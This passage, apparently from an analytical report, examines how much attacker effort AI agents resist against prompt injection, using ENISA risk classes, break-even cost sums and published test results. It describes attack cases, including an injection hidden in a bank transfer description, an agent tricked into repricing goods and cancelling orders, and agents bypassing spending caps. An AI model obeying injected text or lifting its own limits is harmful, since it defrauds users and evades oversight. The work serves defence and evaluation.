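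OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that its AI attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, compared with 13% for people. Some of that gap probably reflects effort rather than skill, because GPT-Red could test many drafts on the target before submitting one, and nobody matched the human attackers' budget to that. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without querying the target, and better once it could query it. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, which is better evidence of skill than the comparison with people. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

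GPT-Red has also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes requests over a chat service and can change prices and place orders. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent before attacking the live one. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Attackers targeting Version C would probably also practise on a simulation first.

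### Learning from failure or simply trying again

Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of queries. A single attacking model, with no training between attempts, either made independent attempts or made them one after another, seeing how the target had responded to earlier ones. Each task was to get a GPT-5-series model to break an instruction from its developer, such as never to reveal a PIN. Both methods succeeded on more tasks with more queries, but the attacker that saw the target's responses did better, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

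*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports no such advantage for jailbreaks. The researchers measured how often the attacker's first attempt worked on each request, then used the repetition formula to predict how often ten independent attempts would succeed. An attacker that saw its history did no better than this prediction in ten attempts. This is a fair use of the formula because the researchers applied it to each request separately, not to the average.

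Both results can be right. Ten attempts may be too few to learn much from, and the lead in the OpenAI experiment was largest at higher budgets. The attacking models and the tasks also differed. Whether adaptation helps probably depends on the attacker's skill as well, because an attacker that can't work out why it failed gains nothing from seeing its failures.

In *IterInject* (2026), feedback seems to have helped an indirect injection attacker a great deal. The attacker rewrites its injection after each failure. On the open model GLM-5.1, it succeeded in 86 of 248 cases, only one of them with the starting text alone. If each try had an independent one-in-248 chance of success, reaching the same total would take up to about 105 tries per case, whereas the successful searches took about six on average. This baseline may be unreliable, because for another target, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reported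 average of 1.62 tries is too low to match the reported counts if the starting text was always the first try.

In a long conversation, the target remembers the attacker's earlier messages, unlike in separate tries where only the attacker learns from feedback. Conversation matters less for an assistant that only summarises email than for one that replies to strangers, as version B could. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacking model trained to persuade another agent to misuse its tools had a success rate of 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three. The attacker limited to one message converged on about 70 tokens, though it could have used many more.

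*APort Vault* (2026), a set of tests on agents that authorise payments, found a larger effect, but it was concentrated in one kind of attack. At three of its difficulty levels, attacks that used forged payment receipts caused one forbidden transfer in 2,184 single-message trials and 112 in 2,183 longer conversations. Five other kinds of attack together caused nine forbidden transfers with one message and 18 in conversation, out of more than 30,000 trials of each type. This breakdown is more useful to a developer of version C than the combined figures, which show attacks succeeding about 14 times as often in conversation. It suggests having ordinary software check receipts against the bank's records.

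### Whether resistance levels off

A developer can rarely afford to test at the full required effort, so it matters whether a small test predicts the result of a larger one. If every scenario has the same constant chance of falling at each query, the share that resists 320 queries follows from the share that resists 150:

$$R_{320} = R_{150}^{\,320/150}$$

The runs by Kurakin and colleagues with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker allow a check.

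| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Predicted for 320 | Measured at 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 74% | 66% |

The formula's prediction is good for the two weaker targets, which is surprising because scenarios surely differ in difficulty. Attackers should break the easy ones first and be left with the hard ones, so resistance should fall more slowly than the formula predicts. The likely explanation is that the attackers were learning as the remaining scenarios got harder, and the two effects cancelled out. They may not cancel out for another agent.

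The prediction was too optimistic for Gemini 4 Argon. At a constant rate, the attacker would have broken about 13 of the 87 surviving scenarios between query 150 and query 320, but it broke 21. Chance could explain the difference, since the numbers are small. However, later queries are plausibly more effective for this attacker, because by then its agents have tried the suggested strategies and can concentrate on the best results.

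Longer forecasts quickly become guesswork, because two points on a curve can't rule out very different outcomes. At the rate of the first 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance would fall to 50% after about 750 queries. At the later rate, it would take about 490. It's also possible that this attacker could never succeed in 60 of the scenarios, and that resistance would never fall to 50%.

Where resistance has leveled off, the cause seems to have been the attacker's limits. The search by Nasr and colleagues stalled on scenarios that people later broke. Wallace and colleagues saw the same when they set two automated attackers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 would have seen resistance level off and might have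 mistaken that level for the agent's true strength.

A low attack success rate can mislead if the agent was trained on the same attacker's attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red and weaker evidence that it resists attackers that use different methods. OpenAI kept some scenarios and some of the strongest attacks out of training. GPT-5.6 improved on those too, though its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

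Developers can test their own forecasts with little extra work. They can record the query at which the attack first succeeded in each scenario, use results from the first half of the query budget to predict those from the second, and compare the prediction with what happened. If the forecast is wrong over a doubling of the budget, they should not extend it to a tenfold increase. Even an accurate forecast applies only to the attacker they tested with.

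For version B, $5,000 of computing would buy about 27,000 queries, and a test that stops at 320 covers just over 1% of them. If Gemini 4 Argon kept losing resistance at the overall rate seen over its 320 queries, almost no scenario would remain unbroken after 27,000. Some might if the attacker cannot break them at all, but only a much longer search could provide evidence of that. The developer can pay for the longer search on the few scenarios that matter most, such as forwarding the reset code, or claim resistance only up to the budget the testers used.

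## Setting the required effort from permissions and exposure

Tests can show how much attacker effort an agent withstands, but how much it should withstand depends on who might attack it and how much harm a successful attack would do. In *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments*, Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues (2021) explain how to set a required level from those two factors. They wrote the method for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to help whole industries decide how strictly to certify the products they rely on. It predates AI agents, but an agent's developer can supply most of the information it requires.

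### From impact and probability to a risk class

The assessors first describe attack scenarios and ask everyone with a stake in the system, such as operators, customers and regulators, to rate the impact of each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They must agree on one rating per scenario, and if a scenario does several kinds of damage, the worst one counts. The assessors then rate the probability of an incident from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (almost certain), using past incidents and what they know about attackers' motives. A matrix converts the two ratings into a risk class.

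| Impact | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 | Probability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, catastrophic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, major | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3, moderate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, minor | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, negligible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The matrix is deliberately pessimistic, with 17 of its 25 cells in class 4 or 5. A catastrophic scenario gets class 5 even if it is highly unlikely, partly because people estimate small probabilities badly. Negligible harm also gets class 5 if it is almost certain, because nobody will put up with it happening constantly. Both rules suit agents. Nobody has a long record of how often fraudsters hijack agents that can pay invoices, so calling such an attack "highly unlikely" would be a guess. An injection that wastes a minute of one user's time can do the same to every user, every day.

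### From likely attackers to an evaluation level

Andrukiewicz and colleagues divide attack potential into motive, means and opportunity. Motive mainly affects the risk class. Means and opportunity place the likely attacker on one of five levels. Each level corresponds to a Common Criteria grade, and all but the top level also correspond to an evaluation that tests resistance to such an attacker.

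| Level | Likely attacker | Common Criteria grade | Evaluation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unskilled | Basic | VAN.1 or VAN.2 |
| 2 | Skilled, with limited resources and opportunity | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3 |
| 3 | Skilled, with significant resources and opportunity | Moderate | VAN.4 |
| 4 | Highly skilled, with significant resources and opportunity | High | VAN.5 |
| 5 | Highly sophisticated, with significant resources and opportunity | Beyond High | None exists |

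By default, the strength of the defences must match the risk class or the attacker's level, whichever is higher. The evaluation follows a similar rule; for example, risk class 3 with a level 3 attacker calls for VAN.4. An industry may depart from these defaults if it records its reasons. Andrukiewicz and colleagues advise thinking carefully about extreme combinations, such as the lowest risk class with a level 4 attacker.

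Level 5 covers states and the most sophisticated criminal groups. VAN.5 tests only against High attackers, so no certificate shows that a product can withstand a level 5 attacker, however low the risk class. Andrukiewicz and colleagues suggest combining several defences that have each passed VAN.5. They warn that a combination of weaker defences may only slow the attacker down, though perhaps long enough for someone to notice and respond.

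Combining defences helps more when they fail against different attacks. If a trained model and a filter each stop 90% of injections, and their failures are unrelated, 1% get through both. If the same injections fool both, 10% get through and the filter adds nothing. A filter that is also a language model may well share the agent's weaknesses. A bank's limit on payments fails for different reasons, so it is a better defence to combine with the model.

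### What "substantial" and "high" mean in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets up the EU's scheme for Common Criteria certificates. A "substantial" certificate corresponds to VAN.1 or VAN.2, and a "high" one to VAN.3, VAN.4 or VAN.5. A "high" certificate may therefore show resistance only to an Enhanced-Basic attacker, the level tested at VAN.3.

The level has to fit the product's intended use. The applicant describes that use and its risks, and the certification body checks that the chosen level is proportionate to those risks. An applicant could justify a lower level for an assistant sold to florists than for the same assistant sold to a bank's payments department.

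The scheme offers little for an agent that needs more than VAN.3, because it allows VAN.4 and VAN.5 mainly for product categories with their own approved evaluation method. The regulation lists two in wide use, smartcards and hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. Anything else needs an endorsed set of requirements for its category or, in exceptional cases, permission from a national authority. The developer of an agent that should resist Moderate attackers will probably have to set and test the level without a certificate, or change the agent so a lower level is enough.

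### Permissions and exposure

An agent's impact depends mostly on its permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests three ways to assess them. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make a decision.

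The impact rating should be based on the harm that remains possible after controls, because a fairly safe product can have a large reachable surface. If an employee has to approve each email from version B, its reachable surface is unchanged, but a hijacked assistant can no longer email out a stolen password-reset code on its own. The data may still be able to leave by other routes, so the developer has to check those too. The developer also needs to rate permissions together, because an agent that can both read private mail and contact outsiders can leak the mailbox, even though each permission alone poses a limited danger.

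Exposure affects the probability of an attack and the attacker's opportunity. It depends on how many outsiders can put content in front of the agent, how often they can do it, and how many copies of the agent they can reach. Versions A, B and C read the same mail, so they have the same exposure. Anyone who knows or guesses an employee's address can try an attack. If the assistant read only mail from colleagues, an outsider would first have to get into a colleague's account.

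Developers can easily overlook a channel through which attackers can reach an agent. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a proof of concept at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They put an injection in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be made to deliver phishing messages. Anyone able to send the customer two cents could reach the assistant this way. The assistant could be dangerous even without permission to move money, because customers trust what they read in their bank's app. The same is true of version A, which can only summarise.

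### How much effort attackers have used so far

Most prompt injections that researchers have found on the public web took little effort. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages for phrases common in such attacks, had a model judge which ones looked out of place, and checked the results by hand. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

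A search for familiar phrases will naturally find unoriginal attacks. The archives also leave out private email, the main route to the office assistant, and most social media. The trend may be more informative than the current level. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

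Some attackers already put in more work. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page. The attempts were hidden in many different ways and meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed ad reviewer. Across the pages it examined, the wording mostly relied on familiar tricks, such as false claims of authority. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks. A good tool would let unskilled attackers carry out attacks that now require skill.

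On the five-level scale, most of these attackers belong at level 1, and the maker of the scam page perhaps at level 2. A new agent should have to withstand more effort than that, because attackers may be using little effort only because little is enough, or because few agents have yet had anything worth stealing. Either could change when a company gives 100,000 people an assistant that pays invoices.

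### An illustrative break-even sum

A rough sum can estimate how much effort an attacker would find worthwhile. Suppose an attacker can send an injection to $N$ agents, at a delivery cost of $c$ each. It works on a share $q$ of them, and each success is worth $V$ to the attacker. The expected takings after delivery are $N(qV - c)$, so the attack is profitable if developing it costs less than that:

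$$D < N(qV - c)$$

The following figures are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| | One valuable target | A product with many users |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached ($N$) | 1 | 100,000 |
| Success rate ($q$) | 10% | 1% |
| Value of a success ($V$) | $50,000 | $20 |
| Delivery cost ($c$) | negligible | $0.001 |
| Development cost the attack can repay | $5,000 | $19,900 |

The mass attack justifies about four times as much investment as the attack on the valuable target, even though each ordinary user is worth 1/2,500 as much and the injection works a tenth as often. At the earlier estimate of 19 cents per query, $19,900 would pay for about 105,000 queries.

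Delivery costs change the result only when they approach $qV$, which is 20 cents per user in the mass attack. If delivery cost two cents per user, roughly the price of the bank transfer, the attack could still repay $18,000. Sending an email costs attackers far less than two cents.

The sum can also be turned round to give the highest success rate at which an attack doesn't pay:

$$q \le \frac{c + D/N}{V}$$

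| Attacker spends on development | Tolerable rate, one valuable target | Tolerable rate, 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| $5,000 | 10% | 0.26% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 1.0% |

The requirement in the top row is the hardest to meet. About $60 pays for 320 queries. With roughly that many, the attacker built by Kurakin and colleagues found a working injection against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. A finished product with its filters on should do better. But even if each working injection succeeded on only 1% of other users' agents, the average success rate would be 0.34%, about forty times the calculated limit for a product with 100,000 users. Better model training seems unlikely to close that gap soon, so a developer would also have to reduce the number of agents an attacker can reach or the value of each success.

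### Where the sum breaks down

Some attackers don't want money. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud was sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop. Google also found file-deleting commands on websites whose owners had nothing to sell. Setting $V$ to whatever such an attacker is willing to spend only restates the problem. Andrukiewicz and colleagues take a better approach, telling assessors to assume that a sophisticated group with a strong reason to attack a system will develop the means. The break-even sum then gives the minimum required effort, which assessors can raise if the likely attackers include such a group.

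The calculation also ignores the victim's losses. Suppose a hijacked mailbox earns a criminal $20 but costs the victim $2,000 to put right. A mass attack with a 1% success rate could then repay about $20,000 of development cost, but it would cause $2 million of damage. Making the attack cost $20,000 would be enough to deter it if all attackers calculated carefully and the developer's figures were right. Since neither is certain, the safety margin should grow with the victims' losses. ENISA's matrix does this crudely by putting every catastrophic scenario in class 5, whatever the attacker would gain.

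Detection helps the developer. If the provider recognises the injection and blocks it after 1,000 deliveries, $N$ falls from 100,000 to 1,000, and the attack can repay only $199. For an attacker who spends $60, the tolerable success rate rises from 0.008% to about 0.3%, close to the rough estimate of 0.34% for a robust model. Detection could therefore help a mass product as much as a very large improvement in the model.

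However, an attacker may be able to send all 100,000 emails within minutes, before anyone reports the first. If the assistant reads mail only on request, the provider has some extra time to remove the message from mailboxes the assistant hasn't yet opened. Attackers can also vary the wording so that the provider has to detect each version separately. Blocking the attack after its first success doesn't protect the single $50,000 target, who needs a defence that stops the action itself.

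### Levels for the three versions

Suppose the vendor sells the office assistant to companies with 100,000 employees in total, and the attacker gains $1 from each success against version A, $20 against version B and $500 against version C. The other figures are the same as for the mass attack. The ratings below are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably move any of them by one step.

| | Version A, summarises | Version B, also sends email | Version C, also pays and runs code |
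|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2, minor | 3, moderate | 5, catastrophic |
| Probability | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk class | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Likely attacker | level 2 | level 3 | level 4 |
| Evaluation under ENISA's method | VAN.3 | VAN.4 | VAN.5 |
| Expert time an attack must exceed | two months | four months | six months |
| Break-even development cost | $900 | $19,900 | $499,900 |

The row for expert time uses the Common Criteria points for a single expert with a rented copy, public documentation and ordinary equipment. At an assumed $1,000 per working day, two, four and six months of work cost about $40,000, $80,000 and $120,000. ENISA's method is therefore much stricter than the break-even sum for version A, somewhat stricter for version B, and more lenient for version C. The points table does not distinguish between attacks that take more than six months, and it does not account for how many customers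 one injection can reach.

For version A, a developer could reasonably require resistance to one week's work by a proficient person, plus $1,000 of automated search. That is far less than VAN.3 implies, because a hijacked version A can only mislead someone, and the developer should record that reason. It would not hold for a bank's assistant, or where employees act on summaries without opening the original message.

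The break-even figure supports requiring version B to withstand two weeks of an expert's time and $10,000 of automated search, about $20,000 in all. That is twice the computing budget in the earlier invented requirement. The best injection found should work on at most 1% of users' agents, which is a different measure from succeeding in 1% of test scenarios. This requirement covers only one level of attacker spending, so the developer also has to check what an attacker can do for $60. On present evidence, version B would probably fail that check unless the provider could detect a campaign quickly. A law firm or a ministry, whose mail interests spies, should use ENISA's four months instead of two weeks.

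For version C, the requirement would be about $500,000, or 500 days of expert work. No developer is likely to run a test that large before each release, and a smaller one couldn't show that the agent met the requirement, so version C shouldn't go on sale in its current form. The developer can still offer most of its functions by making a successful hijack less useful to the attacker.

### Cutting permissions until a lower level is enough

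Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide what to remove. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. Version A has the first two, so it complies as long as it can't send data out by fetching web addresses. Versions B and C have all three.

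Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like version B and describes three ways to fix it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without private data, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication has been permanently disabled.

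The rule is useful because nobody has to estimate the attacker's budget. If the assistant really can't contact outsiders, a cleverer injection won't make it do so. But the rule treats versions B and C alike, although a fraudulent payment can do far more harm than a fraudulent email. An injection can also come from a trusted sender, for example if one employee's assistant is hijacked and writes to colleagues whose assistants read the message. Meta says that the rule isn't sufficient protection by itself. It doesn't address lesser harms such as false statements in a summary, and it can fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

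### How well people check an agent's actions

That last weakness is serious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Hyrax reports a more worrying result from a test by the company, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline.

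In the mass-attack example, a check that stops 13.6% of successful hijacks would lower the break-even cost from $19,900 to about $17,200, and one that stops 89% would lower it to $2,100. The $2,100 figure is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker, because the 89% comes from a fixed set of commands and an attacker can learn to get past the classifier. The commands also came from coding, and a person may recognise a strange payment more easily than a strange line of code.

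The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. People evidently read some requests, perhaps because plans are rarer and matter more to them. This suggests that version C should ask about a few payments rather than every step. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it would change and where it would go. For example, "pay £4,200 to an account this supplier has never used" gives an accountant details to judge that "allow the payment tool?" leaves out.

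Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as another way to avoid tiring people with permission requests. The agent runs in an isolated environment where dangerous actions can't reach anything important. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can also check each tool call against fixed rules, whatever the model has been persuaded to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks those records when the agent calls a tool. In version B, it could mark a reset code as private to the employee and then block the agent from sending it to a stranger, however the request was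 worded. Progent applies rules about which tool calls are allowed, and developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent.

The published results are good, but most of the figures here come from fixed sets of attacks. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL allowed no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop. Its agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

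Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent with an injection designed with the defence in mind. Their agent used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence. They tried one handwritten template, which was probably weak, since it did no better than the standard attacks. They say that a search optimised against the defence remains to be done.

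Such systems also have gaps that testing would not remove. Most of them control actions better than they prevent leaks, and some remain open to indirect leaks like the blocked-address signal described earlier. Their rules also depend on correct labels, so if an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system may treat it as the employee's own instruction. Nor can the rules prevent the misuse of actions they permit. An assistant that may pay known suppliers can still be tricked into paying the wrong invoice from one of them.

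The agent must also be unable to change the rules. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps. A cap offers little protection if the agent can raise it, so it belongs in the bank's or the accounting department's system, under a login that the agent doesn't have.

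The developer could rebuild version C so that the accounting system pays only suppliers whose bank details a person has confirmed, and only amounts that match an existing order. Code would run on an isolated machine with no network connection and no access to the employee's files. Testers could check these limits by issuing forbidden tool calls directly, without first spending weeks on an injection. If the limits held, the most valuable thing a hijacker could still do would be to send email, and version C would need to withstand roughly the same level of effort as version B.

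Tighter permissions can also lower the effort that version B must withstand. Suppose it could write only to addresses that the employee had chosen before it read any outside content, and that this reduced the value of a hijack from $20 to $2. The break-even cost would fall from $19,900 to $1,900, not far above version A's $900. Employees who write mostly to colleagues would hardly notice the restriction, but the assistant would be much less useful to a sales team that answers new customers all day.

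## What developers test against before release

The suggested requirement for version B was two weeks of an expert's time plus $10,000 of automated search. Large developers describe their tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. These reports show how close current practice comes to that requirement.

### OpenAI's always-on agents

OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are probably the closest product on sale to version B. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work without waiting for instructions, and follows up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both dots and the model behind them.

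| Test | Attacker | Attempts | What the attacker knows or learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks on GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 injections collected by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | nothing about this model, because the texts are fixed | an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Flooded inboxes, dots | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 166 in each of 100 inboxes | the agent's rules, task and tools | no successes in 16,600 |
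| Refined emails, dots | GPT-Red | about 26 in each of 100 searches | the same, plus the agent's replies and tool calls after each try | no successes in 2,638 |
| Human testers, dots | people inside and outside OpenAI | no count given | close familiarity with OpenAI's systems | some attacks worked |

In Gray Swan's scenarios, an attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. OpenAI ran these scenarios with safeguards on. In the two email tests, an attack succeeded if the agent took an unauthorised action, such as disclosing private information, forwarding mail or diverting a payment. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its outer safeguards were on for the email tests.

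The flooded inboxes are weaker evidence than the total of more than 19,000 failed attacks suggests. A third of the messages in each inbox were attacks, so a dot had good reason to become suspicious early on, whereas a real inbox might contain only one attack. The 166 attacks on the same dot also aren't independent trials. If each inbox counts as one trial, 100 trials without a successful attack put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3%. Even if all 16,600 emails were independent, the bound would be 0.018%, more than twice the rate at which a $60 attack on 100,000 users breaks even. The test also measures how well GPT-Red's average email works, while a real attacker would send everyone the best one.

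The refined emails are a better test because the conditions were much like those of an attacker practising on a rented copy of the agent. Each email went to a fresh copy with no record of earlier attempts, and GPT-Red was shown which tools the agent had called. But each search had only about 26 tries, which would cost about $5 at the earlier estimate of 19 cents a query, although GPT-Red is probably a better attacker than any model an outsider could rent.

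People did find attacks that worked. OpenAI responded by changing the dots' confirmation policy, the instructions that tell the agent when to ask the user first, and then retested some of the scenarios. Known weaknesses remained at launch, but OpenAI judged release appropriate because attacks typically needed "significant setup", together with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several channels, and were often hard to reproduce. Testing with GPT-Red's emails could not have revealed an attack that also needs, say, a forged Slack message.

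OpenAI's reason is an argument from attacker effort, of the kind that Common Criteria evaluators make about a residual vulnerability. An evaluator would have to put a figure on the setup, though, and OpenAI publishes none. It could mean an afternoon or a month. A permissive instruction also costs the attacker nothing. If one user in twenty gives such instructions, someone who emails 100,000 people reaches 5,000 of them with no extra work. (OpenAI reports that the new policy helped even where the user had told a dot never to ask permission, at least in the scenarios it tested.)

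### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives separate results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported these figures from it:

| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | off | 78.6% |
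| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | on | 57.1% |

This is the most useful format described here because a buyer can look up the setting that resembles their own product. It also shows that the safeguards helped somewhat but were far from a solution. At 200 attempts, they stopped a little over a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Later Claude models have done much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5, and no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 2.3% for similar scenarios and attackers of similar strength. VentureBeat reports that the browser agent on Opus 4.8 was hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. If the Opus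 5 browser result was also measured without safeguards, the model itself has improved greatly. If safeguards were active, filters may account for much of the improvement, and an attacker who learns to evade them could undo it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covers. Anthropic released the new model while disclosing in the card that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

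Google has described its testing methods in more detail than its release decisions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. One of the automated attacks, which Google adapted from a jailbreaking method, uses only the target's text. For its Workspace office products, Google also uses specialist human teams and collects new attacks from people outside the company.

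Google describes the aim of these defences as raising the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack, so that attackers must spend more or use methods that are easier to spot. Attacker effort is the right quantity to care about, but this aim sets no minimum, so raising the cost of an attack from $5 to $50 would satisfy it.

### Why the percentages don't line up

In OpenAI's own results, how much GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends heavily on the measure. Indirect injections from GPT-Red succeeded on 3.77% of queries against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of about 18-fold. On Gray Swan's stored attacks, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold.

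The number of attempts explains little of that gap. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's results would correspond to a success rate of about 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, only a 3.5-fold improvement. A likelier reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red. The threefold figure therefore deserves more weight as an estimate of how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers.

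TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the per-query rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. On the same measure, Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, had a slightly lower attack success rate (2.94%) than Sol, the flagship, so a more capable and expensive model isn't necessarily more resistant.

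On Gray Swan's tests, attacks within 15 attempts succeeded at a rate of 2.0% on Opus 5 and 8.5% on Astra. This comparison between companies would be fair if both models had faced the same attacks with equivalent safeguards. Astra was tested with safeguards on, against injections from the first four months of 2026, and a different selection could easily move the result by several points. Stored attacks also favour some models over others, because an injection usually enters such a collection after working on somebody's model, and models that share that model's weaknesses will do worse. Opus 5 may well be more resistant, but I wouldn't rely on the four-to-one ratio.

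The agent-swarm study at Google DeepMind differs from Gray Swan's test of Astra in almost every respect, including its adaptive attacker and mostly harmless goals. Its 34% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon is four times Gray Swan's figure, but the tests are too different to conclude that Gemini is four times as easy to hijack.

The tests all have a small budget per scenario. The costs below use the earlier estimate of 19 cents per query.

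| Test | Attempts per scenario | Approximate cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's stored attacks | 15 | $3 |
| Refined emails against dots | 26 | $5 |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer | 200 | $38 |
| Google DeepMind's agent swarm | 320 | $60 |
| Automated search suggested for version B | about 53,000 | $10,000 |

These are only rough equivalents. Sending a stored attack costs less than 19 cents, but someone had to invent it first, and the estimate excludes what OpenAI spent to train GPT-Red. Nobody has publicly counted the effort that human testers add. Still, these corrections would not close the gap between $60 and $10,000. Judging by their published tests, developers assume an attacker will give up on a scenario after spending a few dollars, or at most a few tens of dollars, on automated search.

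### Scores without a pass mark

OpenAI and Anthropic set levels in advance for some other dangers. OpenAI publishes a numerical threshold for each of several tests of biological knowledge, including 31% on a virology troubleshooting test, where the smaller model GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. The company's rules require stronger safeguards for models above a certain overall level of capability. OpenAI considers the test results when judging that level, but they don't automatically determine its decision. GPT-6 Sol exceeded two of the four thresholds for "High" capability, narrowly missed one and fell well short of the other, and OpenAI still treated it as highly capable. Anthropic similarly distinguishes models that could help make known biological or chemical weapons from those that could help make new ones.

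For prompt injection, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 instead compare the new model with the previous one. "No worse than the last model" serves as an informal minimum standard, but it is a poor one for agents. If a vendor replaces version A with version C, the product becomes far more dangerous even if the underlying model is twice as hard to fool. Dots raise the same problem, since the model's benchmark score doesn't depend on how many accounts a user connects.

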